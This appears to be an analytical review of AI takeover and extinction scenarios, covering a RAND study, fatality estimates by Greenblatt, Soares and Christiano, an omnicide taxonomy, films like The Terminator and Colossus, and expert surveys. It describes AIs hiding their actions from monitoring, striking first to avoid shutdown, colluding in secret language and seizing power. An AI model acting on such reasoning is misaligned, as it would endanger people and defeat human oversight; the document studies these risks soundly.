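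The two kinds of catastrophe also call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe. To prevent an accumulative one, many agencies would each monitor one part of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread from one bank to another.

### Signs that people are losing economic weight

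So far, automation has made most workers richer. Smith notes that after inflation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, and Barnett points out that two centuries of machines have not produced lasting mass unemployment. But earlier machines took over some tasks and left plenty for people, so we can infer little from this record about machines that could do every task. The number of horses in the United States kept growing through most of the railway age, then fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

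Early evidence about AI itself is mixed. In customer support, less experienced and less skilled workers have gained the most from using it, but AI also seems to be reducing the number of entry-level jobs overall. We can't infer much about political influence from either finding, and a proposed index of how much control people are losing is still at an early stage.

Mohseni, like Cotra, suggests tracking how much AI still depends on people, including for its chips and power. By that measure, people remain indispensable. A fall in workers' share of income would be an ambiguous warning, because they might also own some of the machines. It would be more worrying if ordinary people had to spend more and more of their income on food, land and electricity because demand from data centres kept pushing up prices.

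## How many people would die

The disasters in these scenarios range from a failed attack that kills a million people to one that kills everyone. The number of deaths depends partly on whether AI systems could kill everyone, since they might be unable to reach the last survivors. It also depends on whether they would do so once in power, since they might have no reason to.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

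A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and didn't count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

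They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because there are too few warheads to target everyone or to contaminate all the farmland. The death toll could still be enormous. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites one team's estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and a war between Russia and the United States over 5 billion, largely because smoke would block sunlight and cause crops to fail. Another team predicts much less smoke and a less severe outcome.

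Pandemics came closer to refuting the hypothesis. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team judged that an AI could plausibly cause extinction with an engineered pandemic if it also found a way to kill the communities that had isolated themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one analysis that calls extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk is as high as 1 in 30 over the next century.

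On climate change, the team found that ordinary warming would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. Deliberate and far stronger warming could in principle leave none, though an AI would have to evade international monitoring to cause it. So the hypothesis held for nuclear war and ordinary climate change but not for everything the team considered. Vermeer's overall verdict is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible. According to him, it would need to do four things:

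- adopt extinction as an objective
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat
- persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed
- keep running without people, because it would still have to reach the last survivors after society had collapsed

Vermeer says an AI would need all four of these abilities to succeed, but that developers could plausibly create one that has them, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that an AI could cause considerable devastation short of extinction if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

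The study is most convincing about a sudden attack while people still run the world. An AI that had already taken control would have no deadline and little need for secrecy. It could wait until robots had replaced human workers and then spend centuries looking for survivors. Taking control can also require killing far fewer people than causing extinction would. In May 1940, after several days of fighting, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered almost at once.

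An AI in power might cause human extinction without aiming for it. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios didn't include an AI that covered the Earth with factories for some other purpose. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic monitoring. These measures could save many lives in an attack but would do little to restrain an AI that already ruled.

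### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligent AI would kill people if it didn't care about them at all. Living things contain energy that it could use. The sun contains far more, but the AI could collect both, and if it took most of the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and killing them could be easier than guarding against a rival. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that "we tend to die as a side effect" when an AI that doesn't care about people uses the world's resources for its own ends.

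The worry about a rival gives an AI a strong reason to kill people if it is only slightly more powerful than humanity, but a weaker one if it controls the whole solar system. As a commenter on Soares's post points out, an AI with that much control could use a negligible share of its resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person.

Christiano agrees that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but he puts the chance at about 50%, not 99%. He thinks fast-growing industry would be more likely to ruin the climate than to block out the sun. He mainly objects that Soares doesn't consider how little an AI would lose by sparing people. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would increase its resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about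 $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on things it cares about only slightly. An AI with an equally slight concern for people might therefore let them live.

Soares replied that he was describing an AI with no concern for people at all. He has separate reasons to expect such an AI, mainly that he thinks making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. So he and Christiano disagree more about how likely an AI is to be indifferent than about what it would do if it were.

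### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt used these considerations to make numerical estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he sets out each step clearly enough for others to change it. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken effectively all power, and considers three ways this could kill people.

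| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Motives to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The seizure of power itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | A quarter of people die on average |

Deaths from the seizure of power are the hardest to estimate, because they could range from almost none to most of humanity. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because human resistance would make it harder for it to win or stay in power. Failed attempts to seize power could add to the toll. But killing can provoke a stronger response or drive away human allies. Greenblatt notes that in *AI 2027*, the AIs kill people only after they have won, when killing makes almost no difference to their chances.

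Greenblatt was partly persuaded by human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Commenters on his notes object that people who stage coups want subjects to rule, while an AI might have no use for any. Greenblatt replies that some rulers get their wealth from minerals and need few citizens, yet still avoid mass killing. One commenter answers that these rulers need foreigners to buy the minerals, so they have to worry about sanctions. An AI with its own industry wouldn't have that problem, so coups are probably a better guide to AIs that still depend on people.

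Greenblatt thinks few AIs would actively want to kill people. AIs are trained on a lot of information about humans, so an AI might acquire an odd preference about what humans should be like, and acting on it could kill people. But he expects that most AIs, after thinking about their goals, would want something less specific to the people now alive.

If the three causes were independent, they would give a 22% chance of extinction, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average:

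expected share of people killed = 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

That is about four billion of the people alive today. But his definition of death is broad and includes changing someone into an extremely different person against their will, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of the AI.

Few outcomes may fall near the middle, even with an average death toll of about 50% of humanity. People who saw the environment becoming deadly would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to kill everyone who could threaten it. Hospitals, power stations and armies also protect people quite well until they fail, after which deaths can rise quickly. But an AI that cared slightly about people could produce an intermediate outcome by saving some of them in shelters while the rest died.

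All of these figures assume that AIs have taken over. If the chance of a takeover were 10%, Greenblatt's estimate would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction from a takeover and about 400 million deaths on average. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. The survey is evidence that the worry is common in the field, but not that the researchers can estimate the risk accurately.

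### If AIs care less than Greenblatt expects

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that this isn't enough at about 20%:

chance that a slight motive exists and is enough = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He gives three main reasons why a slight motive might not be enough. An impatient AI might consider even a month's delay too long. Competing AIs might be unable to slow down. Or an AI might never get round to saving people, as large organisations often neglect tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. He then raises his estimate of people's chances a little because some AIs might care much more than slightly, and others might not want to expand quickly.

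A commenter on Redwood Research's blog can't give more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would have even a slight motive. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI with no such motive always kills everyone, and let *c* be the chance that the AI has one. Greenblatt's 25% total then implies about a 12% chance of extinction even when the motive exists:

chance of extinction = (1 − *c*) + 0.12*c*

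| Chance of a slight motive to spare people | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 25% | 51% |
| 35% | 69% | 80% |
| 15% (commenter's upper figure) | 87% | 91% |
| 10% (commenter's lower figure) | 91% | 94% |

The last column keeps Greenblatt's assumption that 35% of people die in takeovers that humanity survives. The totals would be somewhat lower if some indifferent AIs did not aim to expand. Even so, changing this one number makes extinction a very likely result of a takeover rather than an unlikely one.

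The 35% row is Greenblatt's later figure, from the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, for the chance that AIs care enough about people for their own sake. His total is much higher because he also thinks others might reward an AI for sparing humanity. The AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in exchange for living humans. It might also spare people as part of acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate do each other favours because each expects the other to reason in the same way. Greenblatt gives about a 75% chance that trade of either kind would be enough incentive, if the AI cares about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

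This is the least certain part of the estimate, since nobody knows whether such aliens exist or what they would want. One commenter suggests that some might prefer a perfectly preserved copy of humanity to living people, and an AI could store a copy using few resources while it waited for the best offer. Soares wrote that one version of the argument from acausal trade had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it closely. A reader who rejects trade altogether but accepts the rest of Greenblatt's estimate would end up closer to the 35% row.

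Writers also disagree about what slight concern for people would mean in practice. A commenter gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, yet kill everyone to gain one more galaxy. Greenblatt instead means a kind of concern that makes an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much those resources could buy. He thinks people often show this kind of concern, since most wouldn't exterminate an alien species to acquire a galaxy. Critics answer that humans are only one example, and that a mind produced by a different process may not share the trait.

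In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might grant every wish, including one to destroy humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. Or it might keep people but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as humans who love nature might still remove its cruellest parasites.

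These examples are a good argument against expecting a wonderful future from an AI that cares only slightly about people, but a weaker argument that everyone would die, since several leave people alive in strange or unpleasant conditions. Greenblatt also thinks that respecting the wishes of existing intelligent beings is a fairly natural value, which an AI might acquire without any serious effort to align it. Training on human writing could make this more likely, but nobody can yet test whether the value would last once an AI became superintelligent and took power.

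Greenblatt has revised his estimates several times. In an earlier discussion of Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered both estimates. After publishing the notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to perhaps 35%.

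He doesn't think the exact figure should affect what people do, because a takeover would be terrible even if it killed only a quarter of humanity. A commenter on Soares's post disagrees, arguing that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families would die. The commenter compares a false claim of near-certain death to a climate campaigner's claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

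### What rivalry does to the figures

Competition can give an AI a strong reason to let people die. Suppose an AI's industry doubles every month, and it pauses for a month to build shelters for people. If it has no competitors, it gets everything it wants a month later and loses almost nothing in the long run. But if an equal rival keeps growing during the pause, the AI ends up half the rival's size and could lose everything.

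Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Christiano is right, slight concern would protect people much less often. In Greenblatt's calculation, before his later adjustments, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people is:

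without much rivalry: 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.32

with intense rivalry: 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.60) = 0.66

The 0.60 is only an illustrative figure for how often rivalry might make slight concern too weak to matter. Including it doubles the danger, even though the AIs care about people as much as before.

Rival AIs that could trust each other to keep a deal might agree to pause their expansion at the same time, saving people while giving up almost nothing. They would do this only if they wanted to save people, because they could instead agree to expand without fighting each other.

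Rivalry could also make the seizure of power deadlier. Greenblatt argues that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass killing. If five AIs each had an independent 20% chance of benefiting, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would. A commenter replies that the number of AIs matters less than the power of the strongest, because any misaligned AI that still had something to fear from people would benefit from killing them. Greenblatt thinks this underestimates the risks to an AI of killing early, when people could still respond and the AI could gain power gradually instead. An AI that expected a rival to strike first might not have time to gain power gradually.

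### Collapse with survivors

Many people could also die without a takeover, if a war, cyberattack or pandemic broke the systems that supply food and power. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models what would happen to farming if the whole world lost electricity and the industry that depends on it. It covers corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. In the first year, while farmers still had some fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% lower than today.

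Some regions, including parts of Europe and the Americas, could lose up to 75% of their crop yields. Most African countries would lose less because their farms rely less on industry. The true losses would probably be larger than the model estimates, because it leaves out the loss of improved crop varieties.

A 40% fall in yields wouldn't necessarily kill 40% of people. Farmers now feed much of their corn and soybeans to animals, and people could eat these crops themselves. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, argue that even pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare could feed everyone. The world has roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so at that yield:

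1.3 × 1.5 billion ≈ 2 billion tonnes a year

This is about 650 grams of dry food per person per day for 8.2 billion people, which is enough to live on if very little is wasted or fed to animals.

The harder problem would be getting the food to people. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the world stores only a few months' food and that transport would largely fail without industry. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* warns that two-thirds of countries import more food than they export and would be at risk of famine if trade broke down. Cities would be in particular danger because they need constant deliveries. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest using sailing ships and animal-drawn carts, and setting up a radio network to tell people where to go and what to plant. Few people know about such plans, and many of the methods are untested, so the number of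 deaths could depend heavily on preparations before the disaster.

People might cause such a collapse themselves. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that the world could cut off its own electricity to stop a rogue AI. Even if this stopped the AI, it could kill an enormous number of people by disrupting farming and transport. It would make sense only if the alternative was worse and people had no narrower way to shut the AI down.

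Some places would fare much better than others. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on nuclear war, pandemics, cyberattacks and several other disasters, and found no place that was resilient to all of them. Australia did best overall because it is remote, grows plenty of food and has a varied climate. Wealth, democracy and low inequality also seem to help. Some features are both an advantage and a weakness. An island can close its borders to a disease, but it may run out of fuel and medicine if ships stop coming. The review doesn't cover a hostile AI that searches for survivors, against which remoteness might offer little protection.

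Denkenberger and colleagues think losing industry is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they give several reasons why civilisation might not recover. People have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and minerals, although survivors could recover some metals from landfill sites. The climate might be less stable than it was when farming began. Technical knowledge might also disappear. The longer people went without industry, the more likely a supervolcano or asteroid would be to kill everyone who was left.

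Preparation could also improve the odds of recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) recommends "recovery kits" that preserve essential knowledge, and cites the seed vault in Svalbard, Norway, which holds over a million samples. It adds that survivors might not know such stores exist or how to use them. People could also recover without rebuilding the present world. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as irreversible only if people permanently lose the capacity for a viable future, whatever institutions and technology they choose.

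Survivors' prospects would also depend on whether the AI was still operating. A worldwide loss of power would probably shut down most data centres, which could give people time to rebuild without the AI interfering. If the AI kept its own power stations and robots running, people could rebuild only as much as it allowed.

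## Which argument each story rests on

Many of these stories end with nearly everyone dead, but they rest on different arguments, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to another. For example, a war between drone fleets doesn't require an AI that wants anything for itself, so evidence that AI systems lack lasting goals would not count against it.

### Sorting by who intends to kill

Critch and Tsimerman sort cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, with a short decision tree. They first ask whether anybody intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, the next question is whether it was a state, another institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system.

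These five categories cover every case, but some cases fit more than one. For example, a government might start a war that a rogue AI finishes, with both intending to kill. Critch and Tsimerman put each case in the first category that fits, so they would count this war as omnicide by a state. They also borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which a person who aims at one victim and kills another is still a murderer. A government that meant to kill only its enemies would therefore have committed intentional omnicide if almost everyone died as a result.

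Each category has one story. Four have come up already: the robots that let people starve, the drone war, the robotics companies that fight governments, and the two AIs that rule together. In the fifth, a few individuals do the killing. Companies sell realistic simulated worlds, and some customers use them to commit atrocities without consequences. These customers compete on online leaderboards, and destroying humanity becomes a common joke. Some people start to want it for real, whether to avenge past genocides, to give AI a fresh start, to end human suffering or to feel powerful. Groups of them rehearse a worldwide attack in simulation with help from AI systems, fix every flaw they can find, and then carry it out.

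The AI systems in this story do exactly what their users ask, so better obedience would make things worse. The story's weak point is its reliance on rehearsing the attack in simulation, because a simulation reveals only the problems its makers knew enough to include, and the police could use the same software to practise stopping an attack. As evidence that some people already want extinction, Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, but its members propose to stop having children, not to kill anyone.

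The tree is useful for finding out who would have to behave differently, but much less useful for understanding why an AI would want to kill. A takeover by one AI, a war between several and a secret deal between two would all go in the last category, although they require different precautions. The tree also leaves out every outcome in which people survive without power. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately excluded extinction through falling birth rates because it would be less abrupt.

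### Four works of fiction

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States puts a computer called Colossus in charge of its nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two start communicating in a language that people can't understand. When the governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile to force them to restore it. The computers then merge and take control of the world, promising peace and plenty to everyone who obeys. Like the AIs in *AI 2027*, they gain more from cooperating with each other than from serving their governments. But the film leaves out the difficulty of making a deal between AIs with different goals, because the two computers' goals never seem to differ.

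*The Terminator* (1984) is about Skynet, an American defence computer that decides to exterminate humanity. In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), we learn that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. Skynet then fired missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia's reply would kill its enemies in America. This is close to Saklakov's model, in which a high enough risk of shutdown gives an AI a reason to confront people. The films don't explain how Skynet kept its power stations and factories running after a nuclear war. Some people also survive the war and have beaten Skynet by 2029, which is why it sends a killer back in time.

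In Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), America, Russia and China each build a vast computer to run a world war. One of the computers becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. It hates humanity for giving it a mind but almost no way to use it. The story illustrates what a spiteful AI could do. The usual argument for AI takeover requires only an AI that is indifferent to people, such as one whose goal is to make paperclips, and that AI would have no reason to keep five people alive to torture them.

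The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) assumes that one careful programmer could give an AI good values, though alignment researchers are still trying to solve that problem. The programmer builds the Machine to predict terrorist attacks for the US government and teaches it that every life matters. A rival AI, Samaritan, manages society as a whole and kills people who get in the way. The Machine starts at a disadvantage because the programmer, afraid of what it might become, has restricted it. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario has a similar imbalance, since its aligned AI won't do many of the things that its opponents will.

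### The stories side by side

| Story | Whose values diverge | Argument it illustrates | Premise it takes for granted | Added for drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | One AI and humanity | Power helps with almost any lasting goal | Sable has such a goal and becomes much smarter with more machines | The oceans boil |
| Two AIs that rule together | Two AIs and humanity | AIs that no longer need people may use up what people live on | One AI does whatever the other asks | A robot delivers a bribe in a bag of cash |
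| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two AIs and humanity, and two governments | AIs can gain by making a deal at human expense | Neither AI cares about people | Humanlike creatures approve of everything |
| 2026 successor to *AI 2027* | Two hostile AIs, and one that sides with America | An aligned AI can win people a share of the deal | One company succeeds at alignment | The AIs divide up the universe |
| Drone war | Rival governments | Automatic replies escalate faster than leaders can stop them | Drones built to guard borders kill whole populations | One violation leads to world war |
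| Robotics companies | Companies and governments | Robots free an organisation from needing people's consent | Executives throw away their best bargaining position | A secret cyberattack and a private vaccine |
| Simulated worlds | A few people and everyone else | Obedient AI makes small groups far more dangerous | A rehearsed attack works in reality | Leaderboards for atrocities |
| Robots and farmland | Robots and humanity | Machines can outbid people for land | Robots outvote people, then let them starve | Robots form unions |
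| Going out with a whimper | AIs with measurable goals and the people they serve | Training favours what is easy to measure | Owners never manage to get honest advice | Very little |
| Automated companies | Companies and humanity | Competition removes human oversight | AI managers don't protect their own shareholders | People run out of oxygen |
| Collapse in 2040 | Many groups of people | Small harms weaken society until a shock destroys it | Society never recovers | Three continents lose power at once |
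| *Colossus* | Two computers and humanity | AIs can gain more from each other than from people | The computers have no disputes | They fire missiles to restore a connection |
| *The Terminator* | One AI and humanity | The threat of shutdown gives an AI a reason to strike first | Skynet can survive a nuclear war | Time travel |
| *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* | One AI and humanity | An AI may value people's suffering | A mind with nothing to do would come to hate its makers | A century of torture |
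| *Person of Interest* | Two AIs, and the people on each side | One AI can restrain another | A programmer can teach an AI good values | A few people with guns help to decide the contest |

All four works of fiction feature an AI with a will of its own, which gives the audience a villain or a hero. The drone war, the robotics companies, the simulated worlds and the collapse in 2040 don't require such an AI. So people who know the subject mainly from films may overestimate how much the danger depends on machines turning against people, and may think less about the harm people could do to each other with obedient machines.

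### What a story can prove

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories because people who hear that AI could cause extinction often ask "But how?" A story is a good answer because, if each event could plausibly lead to the next, it shows that a plausible path to extinction exists. It also lets readers look for the least plausible step, such as the executives releasing a disease before they have tried to bargain.

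A story is much weaker evidence that something will happen. Suppose it has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only a 17% chance of happening. If the author also names the year it ends, and that year has an even chance of being right, the figure falls to about 8%.

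Readers tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely, because details make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by that same break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although its scenario could not happen unless the first group's did too.

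A story's author also decides how everyone reacts. In most of these stories, governments hesitate, inspectors miss the evidence and rival companies race ahead. Each failure is believable because real institutions have failed in all these ways, but an author can make them fail every time. Tabletop exercises, which the AI Futures Project uses, reduce this problem a little because different players control different sides.

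Multiplying can also mislead in the other direction, because, as Carlsmith warned, longer chains of premises tend to produce lower overall probabilities. And showing that one detail of a story is wrong may refute little of its argument. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about robotics companies, AI companies learn to automate most of their research and development in 2025. That didn't happen, which counts against the story's schedule. But the story rests on the claim that companies with self-sufficient robots might stop obeying governments, and that claim doesn't depend on the year.

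### Many routes to the same end

People worried by these scenarios often reply that the details hardly matter, because many different series of events would lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their story about Sable this way. The argument has two versions that work differently.

In one version, an AI that fails at a step can try again in another way. Suppose each of the five steps has a second method that is still 70% likely to work if the first fails. The chance of getting past each step rises from 70% to 91%, and the chance of getting past all five rises from 17% to about 62%. A strong chess player wins in the same way, by switching to another plan when one is blocked. But a failed takeover attempt might alert people and make the second attempt harder, whereas a chess player loses nothing by abandoning a plan the opponent never noticed.

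The other version counts separate routes to extinction. Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity's survival requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide. If each had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 9.6%. Eliminating one kind would lower that only to about 7.8%, so a government that focused on rogue AI and ignored war would leave most of the danger in place.

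Routes that share a premise are not independent, however. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some AI will develop a lasting goal that sets it against people, and ten takeover stories that each have a 5% chance of coming true if it does:

0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.08

A hundred such stories would bring the total close to 20%, but no number of them could raise it above 20%. A reason to doubt the shared premise is therefore a reason to doubt all of them. Adding the drone war to the list would raise the total more, because it could happen even if no AI ever developed such a goal.

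A takeover could also fail in many ways. Someone could notice it, a rival AI could expose it, or the machines could still need people to repair them. These ways are as easy to list as the ways it could succeed, so neither list is enough to judge how likely a takeover is. The argument that a takeover could happen in many ways is strongest when there is a separate reason to expect one side to win, as when a beginner plays a chess program. Without such a reason, a long list of stories mainly shows how hard it would be to guard against all of them.

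### How experts weigh the pathways

In 2021 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several explanations. On average, the researchers gave:

- 16% to a single AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over
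- 16% to Christiano's "bang", in which many influence-seeking systems defect
- 18% to Christiano's "whimper", in which AI pursues measurable goals and people gradually lose control
- 26% to war and to misuse by people
- 25% to something else

No single story came close to a majority, which fits the idea that there are many routes. But some of the researchers' descriptions of "something else" were variations on the first three stories, so the categories overlap more than they seem to. The survey also predates ChatGPT's public release and the AI agents that followed, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its percentages don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who thought the total risk was 5% and attributed 16% of it to a sudden superintelligence would give that outcome a 0.8% chance.

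*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers each danger separately. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming they took practical and affordable ones.

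| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" is defined much more broadly than extinction, so these figures look alarming beside most extinction estimates. The definition covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion (less than Hurricane Katrina cost), or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Two experts could give the same answer while one imagined a pandemic and the other a stock market crash.

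We also cannot add the risks together, because an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both of the first two. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe. The order of the risks is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for dangerous capabilities (about 17% to 26%) overlaps considerably with the one for competition (about 12% to 22%).

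The experts expected practical measures to help most with competition, where the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%. They may have thought races between developers were easier to restrain than the other dangers, or the drop may be larger because the risk started higher and had more room to fall. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

In written comments, one expert expected many narrow AI agents to cause a series of smaller misalignments within five years, and thought this more likely than a single misaligned superintelligence. Another was less worried about the sudden rise of the first highly capable AI than about large numbers of AI systems working together faster than people could follow. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 24% included power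 centralisation.

The sample probably over-represents worried experts. Experts could nominate themselves, they rated only risks they knew about, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. The number who claimed expertise varied widely by risk, from 34 on environmental harm to 163 on AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes, for which there is little precedent.

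Specialists in catastrophic risk also worry about people seizing power with AI. In February 2026, ahead of a summit for leaders in the field, 43 of 59 respondents said their community should put more effort into preventing this. The average respondent leaned slightly towards putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about priorities, not likelihood, and some may have thought misaligned AI already got enough attention.

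### Forecasts of extinction and mass death

The best-known extinction figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of its questions, about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the question and gave a mean of 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not a typical group, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

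The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In a question about deaths alone, an AI-related catastrophe meant one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered once for a world where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and once for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

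| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, no date given | 5% |
| Specialists in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| Leaders in catastrophic risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
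| AI experts, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

Much of the variation comes from differences between the questions. If nobody died, "Going out with a whimper" would count only in the first and fourth rows. One of the summit's respondents put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A disaster that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge of their own affairs would count only in the last two rows.

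Estimates depend on who is asked as well as on how the question is worded. The specialists and the superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question, but the specialists' median was about eight times as high. Individual estimates can be much higher than the medians. In 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher who was leaving the company gave more than a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

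The 2026 panel's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, and 1% and 5% if it is rapid. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

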